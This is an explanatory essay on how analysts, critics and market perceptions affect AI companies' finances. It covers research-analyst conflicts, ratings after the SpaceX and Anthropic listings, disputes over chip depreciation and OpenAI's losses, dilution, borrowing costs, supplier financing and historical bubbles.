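In 2003 ten investment firms and the analysts Blodget and Grubman settled with the SEC and other regulators for about $1.4 billion, without admitting or denying the allegations. The firms included Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, J.P. Morgan and Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney. According to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*, penalties and repaid profits came to $894 million, and the firms also paid $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. Blodget paid $4 million and accepted a permanent ban from the securities industry (SEC, *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget*, 2003). Grubman paid $15 million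 and accepted the same ban (SEC, 2003).

The settlement also required the firms to separate research from investment banking, and barred them from paying analysts for bringing in banking business or taking them along to pitch for it. For five years, each firm had to offer its customers research from at least three independent firms. Each firm also had to publish its analysts' past ratings and price targets so that investors could check them.

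Later research found that the reforms partly worked. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic ratings became less common, and that analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to rate it highly. But analysts were still reluctant to publish negative ratings, and ratings in general became less informative. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Mike Stegemoller, 2017) found that bias in favour of clients fell substantially at the banks that had settled. It persisted at other large banks, which had to follow only the general industry rules introduced at about the same time. The settlement's extra restrictions, or the embarrassment and fines, seem to have reduced the bias where the general rules alone did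 not.

On 5 December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and the court has approved the change, leaving only general rules in place. Robert Cook, the head of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*. He argues that a FINRA rule adopted in 2015 deals with the same conflicts and covers more than 250 other firms as well. The rule bars bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objects mainly to the loss of a requirement that a chaperone be present whenever analysts and bankers communicate.

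Levitt cites an analyst at a bank outside the settlement who improperly sought business from a company planning to list in 2014. Cook replies that analysts at several banks inside the settlement did the same with that company. The chaperones therefore didn't stop everyone, but neither did FINRA's rules, which already prohibited the conduct in 2014. Corwin and colleagues' data predate the 2015 rule, so they can't show whether the present rules work better than the old ones.

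### Ratings after the SpaceX and Anthropic listings

SpaceX listed about half a year after the SEC's decision. Underwriters' analysts customarily wait 25 days after a listing to publish, although FINRA requires only ten. Firms that did not help sell the shares can publish at any time, as The Star's *Oppenheimer launches Wall Street's first coverage of SpaceX with bullish outlook* (2026) explains. Morningstar, a research firm, had already valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half of what the company was reportedly seeking. Owens, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), saw a 43% chance that SpaceX would never launch its planned orbital data centres.

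When the 25 days ended on 7 July, the underwriters' analysts published nearly all at once. The four banks that led the sale, according to The Daily Upside, all began with the equivalent of a "buy". Deutsche Bank's analysts called SpaceX "the apex of civilizational ambition". According to Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026), 80% of the 21 analysts tracked by the data firm FactSet recommended buying the shares and 10% recommended selling. Tully found no neutral or negative ratings among the underwriters, so the analysts who gave them must have worked elsewhere. This is the pattern Michaely and Womack described, though in a very small sample.

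SpaceX's shares fell 6.8% that day to $149.47, despite an average price target of $236, and within days they were below the $135 the banks had sold them for.

The underwriters had already earned $500 million from the listing, or 0.66% of the money raised, and they can expect more. Morgan Stanley's analysts forecast that SpaceX will need about $84 billion a year from outside investors and lenders from 2027 to 2034, or $672 billion in total. At the same fee rate, the banks would earn about $4.4 billion, though fees on debt will differ. The analysts, who set a price target of $300, also warned that failure to raise this money was among the greatest risks to their forecasts. The text of a research report can be much more balanced than its rating, but headlines mostly report the rating and the price target.

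Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley earned $113 million each from selling Anthropic's shares in its IPO, and J.P. Morgan and Citigroup earned roughly $55 million each, according to Chittum (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*. If these banks' analysts wait the usual 25 days, they will publish their ratings around 14 December, so the early ratings should all come from firms that did not sell the shares. Those ratings were still mostly positive. Baystreet.ca's *Anthropic’s Stock Receives Buy Rating Ahead Of IPO* reported that New Street Research rated Anthropic a buy before it listed, and 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元* reported that Melius set a target of $155. By 1 December, at least a dozen analysts rated the shares a buy, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026).

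Fees from the listing can't explain that. Some of these firms may hope for a role in a later share sale, and analysts may prefer to cover companies they like. They may also be right about Anthropic. The absence of "sell" ratings is almost no evidence. If each of 15 analysts independently had the usual 4.2% chance of recommending a sale, there would be about a 52% chance that none of them did.

The word "buy" has also become vaguer. Baird, a broker that began covering Anthropic that week, rated it a buy with a target 13% above its share price at the time. On Merrill Lynch's old scale, that would have been an "accumulate".

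### Michael Burry and the life of an AI chip

Critics have looked harder at the accounts of the companies that buy AI chips. In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crash, published an argument on X about depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading an asset's cost over the years a company expects to use it. If the asset has no resale value at the end, the yearly charge is its cost divided by its useful life. A longer life means a smaller charge and a higher profit.

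Suppose a company buys $12 billion of chips every year. The table shows its depreciation, in billions of dollars, if it assumes the chips last six years or three years.

| Year | Charge, six-year life | Charge, three-year life | Extra profit from assuming six years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

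If the company makes $20 billion a year before depreciation, its third-year profit is $14 billion if it depreciates its chips over six years and $8 billion if it depreciates them over three, even though it has spent the same cash. The difference disappears by the sixth year because the company's purchases have stopped growing. If they kept growing, the gap would grow too. Under the six-year method, the balance sheet still includes $18 billion of cost that the three-year method would already have charged. If the chips are worthless after three years, the company will have to write that amount off.

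Burry argued that Nvidia brings out new chips every two or three years, so the large technology companies should not have lengthened the lives they assume for their computing equipment. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its profits by about 27% and Meta by about 21%.

Nvidia replied in a memo to sell-side analysts, arguing that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that older models, such as the A100 released in 2020, were still heavily used and earning good margins. Burry answered that a chip can be in constant use and still be worth little.

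Both sides could be right about the same chip. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, earns $15,000 in its first year, and then earns 40% less each year than the year before. Over six years it earns about $35,700, 82% of it in the first three. The chip runs for six years, as Nvidia's argument requires, but a company that spreads the cost evenly over those years has recorded only half of it as an expense after three. Resolving the dispute therefore depends on knowing how fast the rental price of old chips falls, so showing that they are still in use isn't enough.

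The buyers themselves disagreed about how long servers last. For 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of some of its servers to five and a half years, which cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Amazon's decision is stronger evidence because it lowered the company's own profit, but a five-year life is still much closer to Nvidia's position than to Burry's.

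Burry also had a financial stake in the argument. His fund had reported options to sell a million Nvidia shares and five million shares of Palantir, a data analysis company, at set prices, so it would gain if the shares fell. Many news stories valued the Palantir position at $912 million, the market value of the shares, but Burry said the options had cost $9.2 million. Readers who took the larger figure as the amount he had spent would have overestimated it about a hundredfold.

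### Ed Zitron's case against OpenAI

Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who has criticised the AI industry for years, argued in a July 2026 essay that the AI bubble is essentially an OpenAI bubble. He wrote that OpenAI's failure would do to AI what the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers did to finance in 2008. 凤凰网's *空头1.5万字警告：OpenAI将崩溃，"雷曼兄弟"在逼近？* (2026) summarises his argument.

The bearish argument about OpenAI starts with the cost of serving users. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more person, but every question to ChatGPT uses chips and electricity, and many users pay little or nothing. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and an operating loss of $9.3 billion, or about $1.63 for each dollar of sales. Its partners are building data centres that will take years to pay for themselves. OpenAI therefore has to keep raising money.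 In this view, the $122 billion it raised in March is not a sign of health, because a company that could fund itself would not have needed it. If investors refused to provide more, suppliers that had built for OpenAI would lose the customer they were counting on.

An invented example shows where the argument could go wrong. Suppose a service has 95 free users who each cost $1 a month to serve, and five subscribers who each pay $20 and cost $8. It takes in $100, spends $135 and loses $35. With twice as many users of each kind, it loses $70, as Zitron would expect. But if the cost of answering a question halves, the original service makes a profit of $32.50. If everyone then asks twice as many questions, it loses $35 again. Falling costs make the service profitable only if usage per person grows more slowly than the cost per question falls, or if more people pay.

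OpenAI's later results partly support each side. Its loss per dollar of sales fell by a third between the first and third quarters, to about $1.09, but its total loss rose from $9.3 billion to about $11 billion. The third-quarter figures leave out some costs, so the true improvement may be smaller.

The replies to Zitron vary in quality. Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, once suspected a bubble but now believes in AI's long-term value, because models can reason and understand context. That is a judgement about the technology, which could succeed even if OpenAI went bankrupt. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, keep raising their spending, which shows that they expect demand, but Zitron argues that such expectations are wrong.

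The comparison with Lehman Brothers is the weakest part of his case. Lehman relied on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew at a day's notice. OpenAI's shareholders can't ask for their money back, and the company holds more than $130 billion in cash, so it would probably decline over years, through smaller funding rounds and cancelled contracts. His point about dependence on investors has held up better. MarketWatch, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that by December OpenAI had cut the sum it was seeking from $30 billion to $20 billion and its proposed valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Even the lower figure was 47% above its March valuation of $852 billion.

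Zitron sells subscriptions to his newsletter, and Burry began selling his own in November 2025. Subscription income depends more on attention than on whether share prices fall, so critics lose little of it when they are wrong.

### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm that sells investment research by subscription, published a memo written as if from 2028. In its scenario, AI works so well that companies lay off large numbers of highly paid office workers. Those workers spend less and default on their mortgages, struggling companies cut costs by buying more AI, and share prices collapse. Citrini presented this as a possibility, not a forecast. The memo reached millions of readers on social media.

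The next day the S&P 500 fell about 1%. IBM and the software company Datadog dropped sharply, while shares in the grocery chain Kroger and the bleach maker Clorox rose. That pattern fits the memo, since investors were selling companies that AI might harm and buying ones that sell everyday goods. The memo contained almost no new facts, so any effect it had on prices came from its narrative.

The size of that effect is much less clear. A 1% daily move is ordinary for the index, and new US tariffs were also in the news. The fear was older than the memo. A week earlier, Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026), in *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI*, had described two weeks of falls among insurance brokers, wealth managers, property services and software companies. Logistics shares had dropped after an announcement by a former karaoke company with quarterly sales under $2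 million. The market was already so nervous that the selling blamed on Citrini's memo may have happened anyway.

The memo was also an unusual kind of bad news for AI companies, because Citrini's scenario requires AI to succeed. A reader who believed it might have bought shares in AI companies while selling nearly everything else. Zitron and Burry, by contrast, doubted that AI companies and their customers would earn enough. Wittenstein and Vlastelica point out that investors feared both that AI would destroy other industries and that spending on it would never pay off, though Julia Wang of Nomura, a Japanese bank, remarked that the two could not both be true.

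The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal of the memo's economics within days. By then Citrini had gained a very large audience for its paid research, and would have done so whether or not the scenario was plausible. FINRA's rules require brokers' analysts to disclose their conflicts of interest prominently in their reports. The rules don't apply to people who write newsletters or post on X, so readers mostly depend on what these critics choose to reveal.

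## How perceptions change a company's real finances

Analysts, critics and journalists can change what people think of an AI company, but those opinions affect its finances only when someone acts on them. Even then, most share trading has no direct effect. When one investor sells CoreWeave shares to another at a lower price, CoreWeave has as much cash as before. The lower price affects its finances when it next tries to borrow money, sign a long contract or hire an engineer, and the people it deals with have seen that price.

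### Reflexivity and the research on it

In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), the investor George Soros argued that people in markets change the situation they are trying to understand, because they act on their beliefs about it. He called this two-way link between beliefs and facts reflexivity.

One of Soros's examples was the American mortgage trust of around 1970, which raised money from shareholders and lent it to builders. A hypothetical trust with 10 million shares and $100 million of loans at 12% earns $1.20 a share. Investors expect growth and pay $20 a share, twice the value of the loans behind it. The trust sells them 10 million new shares, lends out the $200 million at the same 12%, and now earns $36 million on 20 million shares, or $1.80 each. Earnings per share have grown by half because investors expected them to grow. Had investors paid only $10 for the new shares, earnings would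 have stayed at $1.20 a share. Many real trusts collapsed in the mid-1970s, when builders could not repay their loans and the premium on the shares disappeared.

Reflexivity is hard to test as a general theory because it is consistent with both a boom that continues and one that ends. Economists have made more progress on narrower questions. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (2012), a review of this work by Philip Bond, Alex Edmans and Itay Goldstein, describes two main ways in which trading between investors can affect a company that receives none of the money. Managers and lenders learn from the share price, reasonably assuming that traders know things they don't. Managers whose pay depends on the share price also take it into account when making decisions.

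Bond and his colleagues also distinguish a price that forecasts a company's value well from one that helps people make better decisions about the company. If lenders abandoned a sound company because its shares had fallen, and so bankrupted it, the low price would be an excellent forecast of a bankruptcy it helped cause. For the same reason, if an AI company fails after a wave of bad coverage, the failure alone doesn't prove that the coverage was factually correct.

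A company with plenty of cash can ignore a share price it thinks is too low, but one that has to sell shares to pay for its next project may drop the project instead. In *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003), Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler ranked US companies by how much they depended on selling shares, judging from their cash flow, cash holdings, dividends and debt. Investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth.

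A share price also rises when a company has good projects, so this result could partly reflect the company's actual prospects. Harald Hau and Sandy Lai found a cleaner case in *Real Effects of Stock Underpricing* (2013). During the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis, investment funds that had lost money on bank shares had to sell shares in companies that had little to do with banking. Companies whose shares fell in these forced sales invested less and employed fewer people than their industry peers, and the effect was concentrated among those short of finance.

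A loss-making AI company's spending will probably follow its share price unless it holds a lot of cash, as the largest ones do. OpenAI, with more than $130 billion, can wait out several bad months. A change in investors' mood should hurt a data centre company with large debts and little cash sooner, because it has to take whatever price they offer.

### What a lower valuation costs

When a company sells new shares, the stake it gives up is

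stake = money raised / (valuation before the new money + money raised)

OpenAI sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September 2026 and later accepted $1.25 trillion. If both figures are "pre-money", meaning they exclude the new investment, raising $20 billion would require OpenAI to sell 1.41% of the company (20/1,420) at the higher valuation and 1.57% (20/1,270) at the lower one. The difference of about a sixth of a percentage point is worth some $2 billion, which would cover less than three weeks of OpenAI's recent operating losses.

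The same calculation gives part of g, the feedback strength in the toy model. If OpenAI is really worth $1.4 trillion and pessimism forces it to sell shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 10.7% too low, its existing shareholders lose 10.7% of the 1.57% stake sold, or 0.17% of the value of their shares. The fraction of the price fall that becomes a real loss for them is therefore 0.0157, the size of the stake sold. If OpenAI had to raise half of its $750 billion of computing commitments by selling shares at $1.25 trillion, the stake would be 23% and g would be 0.23. A 10% fall in price would then grow to 13% over several years.

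This calculation applies only if the low price undervalues the company. If OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion, its existing shareholders lose nothing when it sells shares at that valuation. Even if the price is too low, the new shareholders gain what the old ones lose, and the company receives the same $20 billion. The company's finances suffer when it raises less than it planned to spend.

A high valuation limits the dilution of existing shareholders, and the benefit can be much larger when a company raises large sums in quick succession. NDTV's *Anthropic Files For US IPO In Potential Watershed Moment For AI* reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion at $965 billion in May, both post-money. The May investors got 6.7% of the company. At a pre-money valuation of $380 billion, they would have got 14.6%. But revenue growth more than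 accounts for the higher valuation. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion to $47 billion between the rounds, so its valuation fell from about 27 times revenue to 21 times.

### Lenders, suppliers, customers and staff

Lenders charge more interest when they think default is more likely. If a lender wants to earn 5% on average and sees a 2% chance of losing the whole loan within a year, it has to charge about 7.1%. If it sees a 5% chance, it has to charge about 10.5%. On $10 billion of debt, that change of opinion costs the borrower nearly $340 million a year, which leaves it with less money to repay the loan and makes default slightly more likely.

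OpenAI struggles to get affordable loans because it has no credit rating, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. Anthropic had taken on $6.2 billion of debt before it listed. In *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, Ortutay (2026) attributes the rising cost of borrowing partly to the AI industry's enormous need for cash and partly to fears of inflation. Inflation fears would raise an AI company's interest bill even if lenders' opinion of the company improved.

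Suppliers also lend to AI companies. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays rent on chips with $42 billion of notes to the chip designer Broadcom. The interest compounds because Anthropic adds it to the debt instead of paying it in cash. If the whole sum were outstanding for five years, the debt would grow to about $65 billion at 9% interest, compared with $59 billion at 7%. If caution led Broadcom to charge those two extra percentage points, it would cost Anthropic nearly $6 billion.

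Rijo also found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Under terms like these, a bad quarter could reduce a company's funding even if no journalist wrote about it.

Customers worry about a supplier's finances when they expect to depend on that supplier for years. Ali Hortaçsu, Gregor Matvos and colleagues studied this in *Indirect Costs of Financial Distress in Durable Goods Industries* (2013), using wholesale auctions of used cars. When the cost of insuring a carmaker's debt against default went up, its cars sold for less, and the drop was larger for cars with more years of use left. Buyers presumably worried about getting warranty service and spare parts.

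A company that rebuilds its software around one AI model is in a similar position, but one that pays by usage can switch next month and has less reason to care about its supplier's finances. It is unclear from OpenAI's sales how much customers care. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, with two months of bad headlines in between. Nervous customers could explain the flat revenue, but so could competition or OpenAI's aggressive price cuts, which reduce revenue per customer until usage catches up.

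AI companies pay staff partly in shares. An engineer promised $1 million in shares at $100 each receives 10,000 of them. If the price falls to $70, those shares are worth $700,000 and a rival's offer looks better. To offer the next recruit the same $1 million, the company has to either issue 14,286 shares, which dilutes existing shareholders, or make up the difference in cash, which raises its cash burn.

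In August, wealth advisers told The News International (*AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees*, 2026) that clients who worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies were asking in nearly every meeting what would happen to their money if this was a bubble. Nicholas Garcia of the advisory firm Compound Planning thought only about 5% were panic sellers, and that many more planned to sell once the shares reached particular prices. At another firm, roughly half the clients wanted to own less technology stock and the other half were preparing to buy after a crash. Selling into a rise and buying after a fall weaken the feedback loop between perceptions and finances. But these employees have hired advisers, and they may be calmer than the rest.

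### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later it sold 980 million at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Ortutay presented the price as above the expected range and a sign of enthusiasm. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) called the same valuation lower than anticipated. Both descriptions are defensible, because the price was above the planned range but the valuation was below the roughly $2 trillion people had talked of in the summer.

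Reports also differ on how much Anthropic raised. Landymore repeated the *Financial Times* figure of $81 billion, while other writers put it at about $100 billion. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that the public sale had raised $93.5 billion in total. *Anthropic IPO haul rises to $93.5 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (Basil, 2026) gives the same figure.

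| What the figure counts | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| 980 million shares, as priced on 18 November | $81.3 billion |
| The same, with 147 million more that the banks had an option to buy | $93.5 billion |
| Shares sold privately to seven technology companies | $26.0 billion |
| Public and private sales together | $119.5 billion |
| The part of that total which went to Anthropic | $117.6 billion |

The last two rows differ because some earlier shareholders sold shares in the listing and kept the proceeds. All these figures are before the banks' fees.

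On the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic had already sold its shares at $83, so it received none of the increase. If it had sold them at the first day's closing price, it would have raised about $15.6 billion more from the public sale. It is unclear whether it could have done so, since the shares fell 8.5% on the second day, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026), and were below $83 by late November. Investors' enthusiasm on the first day brings a company money only if it lasts until the company next sells shares.

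Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand before the listing. The sale brought that to nearly $250 billion, before fees and any spending since. Anthropic's contracts require it to pay $70 billion for computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months, and $900 billion over the coming years, according to Ortutay. The cash covers more than three years at the first year's rate, though the payments will grow. Anthropic can now sign for chips and data centres that a company with the same customers and less money could not, so investors' confidence in its future sales makes those sales more likely.

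### OpenAI from September to December 2026

In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It was still looking for investors in October when a report put its annualised revenue $20 billion below earlier accounts. On 30 October, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI now wanted about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). Reports put the amount it had secured at about $11 billion. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC figure of $15 billion and presented the valuation as a new benchmark for the industry. By early December, OpenAI had extended the round, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026), and the *Financial Times* was describing the same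 valuation as a retreat.

OpenAI had ruled out a 2026 stock market listing by 13 September, more than two months before Anthropic's shares traded. The postponement has still become part of the story of OpenAI's decline, and Kitson writes that Anthropic's listing led OpenAI to move its own to the first half of 2027, which doesn't fit the dates well. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) gave safety as the reason. Two days later Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that the chief executive did not blame the markets.

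That may not be the whole explanation. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was considering a delay to hold out for a $1 trillion valuation, and that SoftBank's shares fell on the news. So OpenAI was already considering the price investors would pay before the summer, and the trouble with the autumn funding round can't have caused an earlier decision.

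### Testing the "doom loop"

In *OpenAI's doom loop*, Blakeley (2026) argues that OpenAI may be at the start of a spiral of rising losses and falling investment. In this downward form of reflexivity, investors turn together on a company that looks weak, which makes raising money more expensive and increases its losses. The simpler explanation is that investors compared OpenAI's results with Anthropic's and decided that $1.4 trillion was too much.

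The *Financial Times* put OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at about $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic's total operating losses to date. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that documents seen by *The Wall Street Journal* showed an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The difference is probably due to costs that adjusted figures leave out, such as staff pay in shares. For a fairer comparison, the table uses the larger figure for OpenAI and the reported operating loss for Anthropic.

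| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Loss for each dollar of revenue | $1.35 | $0.03 |
| Valuation in November | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Valuation as a multiple of revenue (quarter × 4) | 31 | 22 |

OpenAI was asking investors to pay about 40% more per dollar of sales than Anthropic's new shareholders paid, although it grew at the same speed and lost far more. Counting Anthropic's revenue net, as OpenAI counts some of its own, would raise Anthropic's price-to-sales multiple only to about 24. An investor could have turned OpenAI down on these numbers alone, regardless of any narrative about the company.

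The timing also supports the plain explanation. OpenAI's losses were already growing in the first half of the year, when it had just obtained $122 billion of commitments, so a shortage of investors can't have caused them. Financing trouble has not yet visibly affected OpenAI's accounts. The company cut its target by $10 billion, which is less than one quarter's operating loss, and its cash would cover more than two years of losses at that rate.

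Still, the losses can't fully explain the difficulty, because investors accepted larger losses relative to revenue in March. OpenAI's first-quarter operating loss was $1.63 for each dollar of revenue, and its March valuation of $852 billion was about 37 times that quarter's annualized revenue. By the autumn, both the loss per dollar of revenue and the valuation relative to sales were lower. If investors cared only about those two ratios, the second round should have been easier to fill.

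A change in mood is only one possible explanation. In March, investors couldn't use a stock exchange to buy a large stake in a company that makes leading AI models, but by late November anyone could buy Anthropic shares. Landymore cites an investor in both companies who thought Anthropic's listing had hurt OpenAI more than anyone else. Money was also scarcer. Blakeley points out that the big technology companies had borrowed more than $350 billion from bond markets during the year, and Anthropic's share sale raised a further $119.5 billion. Investors with limited funds may have passed over OpenAI without thinking any worse of it.

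Some of investors' complaints concerned perception. According to Landymore, they were frustrated that OpenAI's finances were so opaque. Kitson adds that some backers disliked the way the company presented the lower valuation to them as an advantage, and that advisers to wealthy clients had found an unprecedented lack of interest. An investor who can't check the figures will reasonably ask for a lower price, so confusion over OpenAI's revenue may be reducing what investors will pay, though nobody outside the round can say by how much.

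OpenAI responded to its critics by telling investors that it had nearly 100 million paying subscribers and that revenue would rise from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. The 2026 forecast is close to certain. Revenue was $22.4 billion in the first three quarters and would be about $12.5 billion in the fourth at November's annualised rate of $50 billion. The 2027 forecast requires average monthly revenue of $8.75 billion, more than twice the November level.

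In a real doom loop, OpenAI would cancel data centres for lack of money, pay sharply more to borrow, or lose customers who feared it would close, and its sales would then suffer. OpenAI has reported nothing like this so far. These things take longer than three months, which is one reason to take Blakeley's "may be at the start" seriously and to doubt anyone who is already sure.

### Suppliers that pay their customers

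Blakeley also worries that OpenAI's difficulties could spread through the companies that supply it. Many of them also finance it, an arrangement that critics call circular financing. In a simple version, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit. It has $3 billion less cash than before, and shares that it values at $10 billion. If the AI company thrives, this was a good investment. If the shares become worthless, the chipmaker has in effect given the chips away, and has lost $3 billion instead of making the $7 billion it reported.

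The deal looks to outsiders like two pieces of good news, because the AI company has attracted a famous investor and the chipmaker has a large new order. Journalists and analysts may count each as evidence of demand, though both come from a single decision by the chipmaker.

A loan guarantee ties companies together before any money changes hands. Lenders might want 11% from a young data centre company but only 6% if a chipmaker promises to repay them should the company fail. On a $10 billion loan, the data centre company would save $500 million a year because lenders trust the chipmaker to keep its promise. A scandal at the chipmaker would weaken that trust, and its customers would find it harder to borrow, whatever the state of their own businesses. Blakeley lists the November scandal at Nvidia, which led its chief executive to resign, among the reasons investors lost their appetite for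 AI shares and bonds.

Nvidia has provided around $100 billion in equity investments and more than $530 billion in guarantees and lease backstops to its customers, according to the *Financial Times* columnist Gillian Tett, whom Blakeley quotes. A lease backstop is a promise to take over a customer's rent if it can't pay. The total is more than a sixth of Nvidia's $3.6 trillion market value in mid-November. Nvidia won't have to pay most of this if its customers stay solvent, and it could rent out some of the data centres it took over. But customers would be most likely to fail during a slump in AI spending, when Nvidia's own sales would be falling and the data centres would be hard to rent out.

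Anthropic's private share sale is a milder case. The seven buyers (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) supply chips or computing power to Anthropic or to the companies it rents from. Their $26 billion equals more than a third of what Anthropic has to pay for computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months. They paid the same $83 a share as the public, and Anthropic could probably have sold the shares to someone else, since it had just enlarged the public sale and raised the price. But a supplier has an extra reason to buy, because some of the money will come back to it as sales. The purchase is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's value than the same purchase by a pension fund would be.

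The usual comparison is with the telecoms boom. Around 2000, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent young phone companies the money to buy it. By the autumn of that year Lucent, the leading American manufacturer, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly 8% of its market value. This included up to $2 billion in financing it had agreed in 1998 to provide to Winstar. The loans kept Lucent's sales growing, and rising sales supported its share price. Then investors stopped funding phone companies. In April 2001 Lucent declined to advance Winstar about $90 million more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy and blamed Lucent. Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent. Its annual revenue more than halved between 2000 and 2002, mostly because customers across the industry cut orders, including some that Lucent had never financed.

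Phone companies had built far more capacity than anyone used, whereas AI companies say they are short of chips, and OpenAI's revenue has nearly tripled in a year. This difference only partly reassures a lender, because Winstar's sales were also growing fast until it failed. Winstar failed because it needed new money every few months and could no longer get it. Nvidia's exposure is also about twice as large as Lucent's relative to market value. It is harder to see because a loan appears on the lender's balance sheet, while most of Nvidia's guarantees stay off its balance sheet unless a customer looks likely to stop paying.

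## Why warnings can fail to stop a boom

On 5 December 1996, near the end of a speech on the history of central banking, US Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high and exposed them to a long decline like Japan's (Federal Reserve Board, 1996). He did not answer the question or say that US shares were overpriced. He added that central bankers need not worry about a bubble whose collapse would leave production and jobs unharmed.

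Investors took the question as a warning. Asian markets fell at once and European markets followed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan's Longer View* (1996). In New York, the Dow opened 144 points (2.2%) down but closed only 55 points down, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Irrational Exuberance 20 Years On*. The S&P 500 lost 0.64%, less than it moves on many ordinary days. The speech may not explain all of that loss, because figures released that Friday showed higher unemployment and fast-rising wages. The falls in Asia are better evidence that the speech mattered, since trading there had ended before the figures came out.

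Then the rise resumed. Elfenbein (2014) calculated in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18* that the Wilshire 5000, an index of nearly all US shares, had returned another 114% including dividends by its peak in March 2000. Technology shares rose more sharply, then fell more sharply. R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now* puts the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq at 1,392 at the time of the speech and 4,106 at the end of 1999. By September 2001 it was back at its December 1996 level. An investor who sold technology shares the day after the speech and one who held them for nearly five years ended up with roughly the same amount, but the seller had to watch prices nearly triple in between.

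Greenspan raised interest rates in 1994 and, according to the Los Angeles Times, cooled speculation. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive for everyone, while a speech works only on people it persuades. Greenspan later said that bubbles are almost impossible to stop once they start, according to Bloomberg's *Greenspan's Irrational Exuberance Looks Entrenched, 20 Years On*.

### The cost of betting against a boom

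If professional investors agreed with Greenspan, they could have made money by selling, and their selling should have ended the boom. Investors who own no shares can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later to return to the lender. A short seller gains the amount the price falls, but there is no limit to the loss if it rises.

A fund that sold short $100 of the whole US market after the speech would have needed $214 by March 2000 to buy the shares back and pay the lender the dividends. The market would have had to fall 53% from its peak for the fund to break even. A losing short position also grows as the price rises, because the fund owes more, whereas an investor who buys a share that falls has less left to lose.

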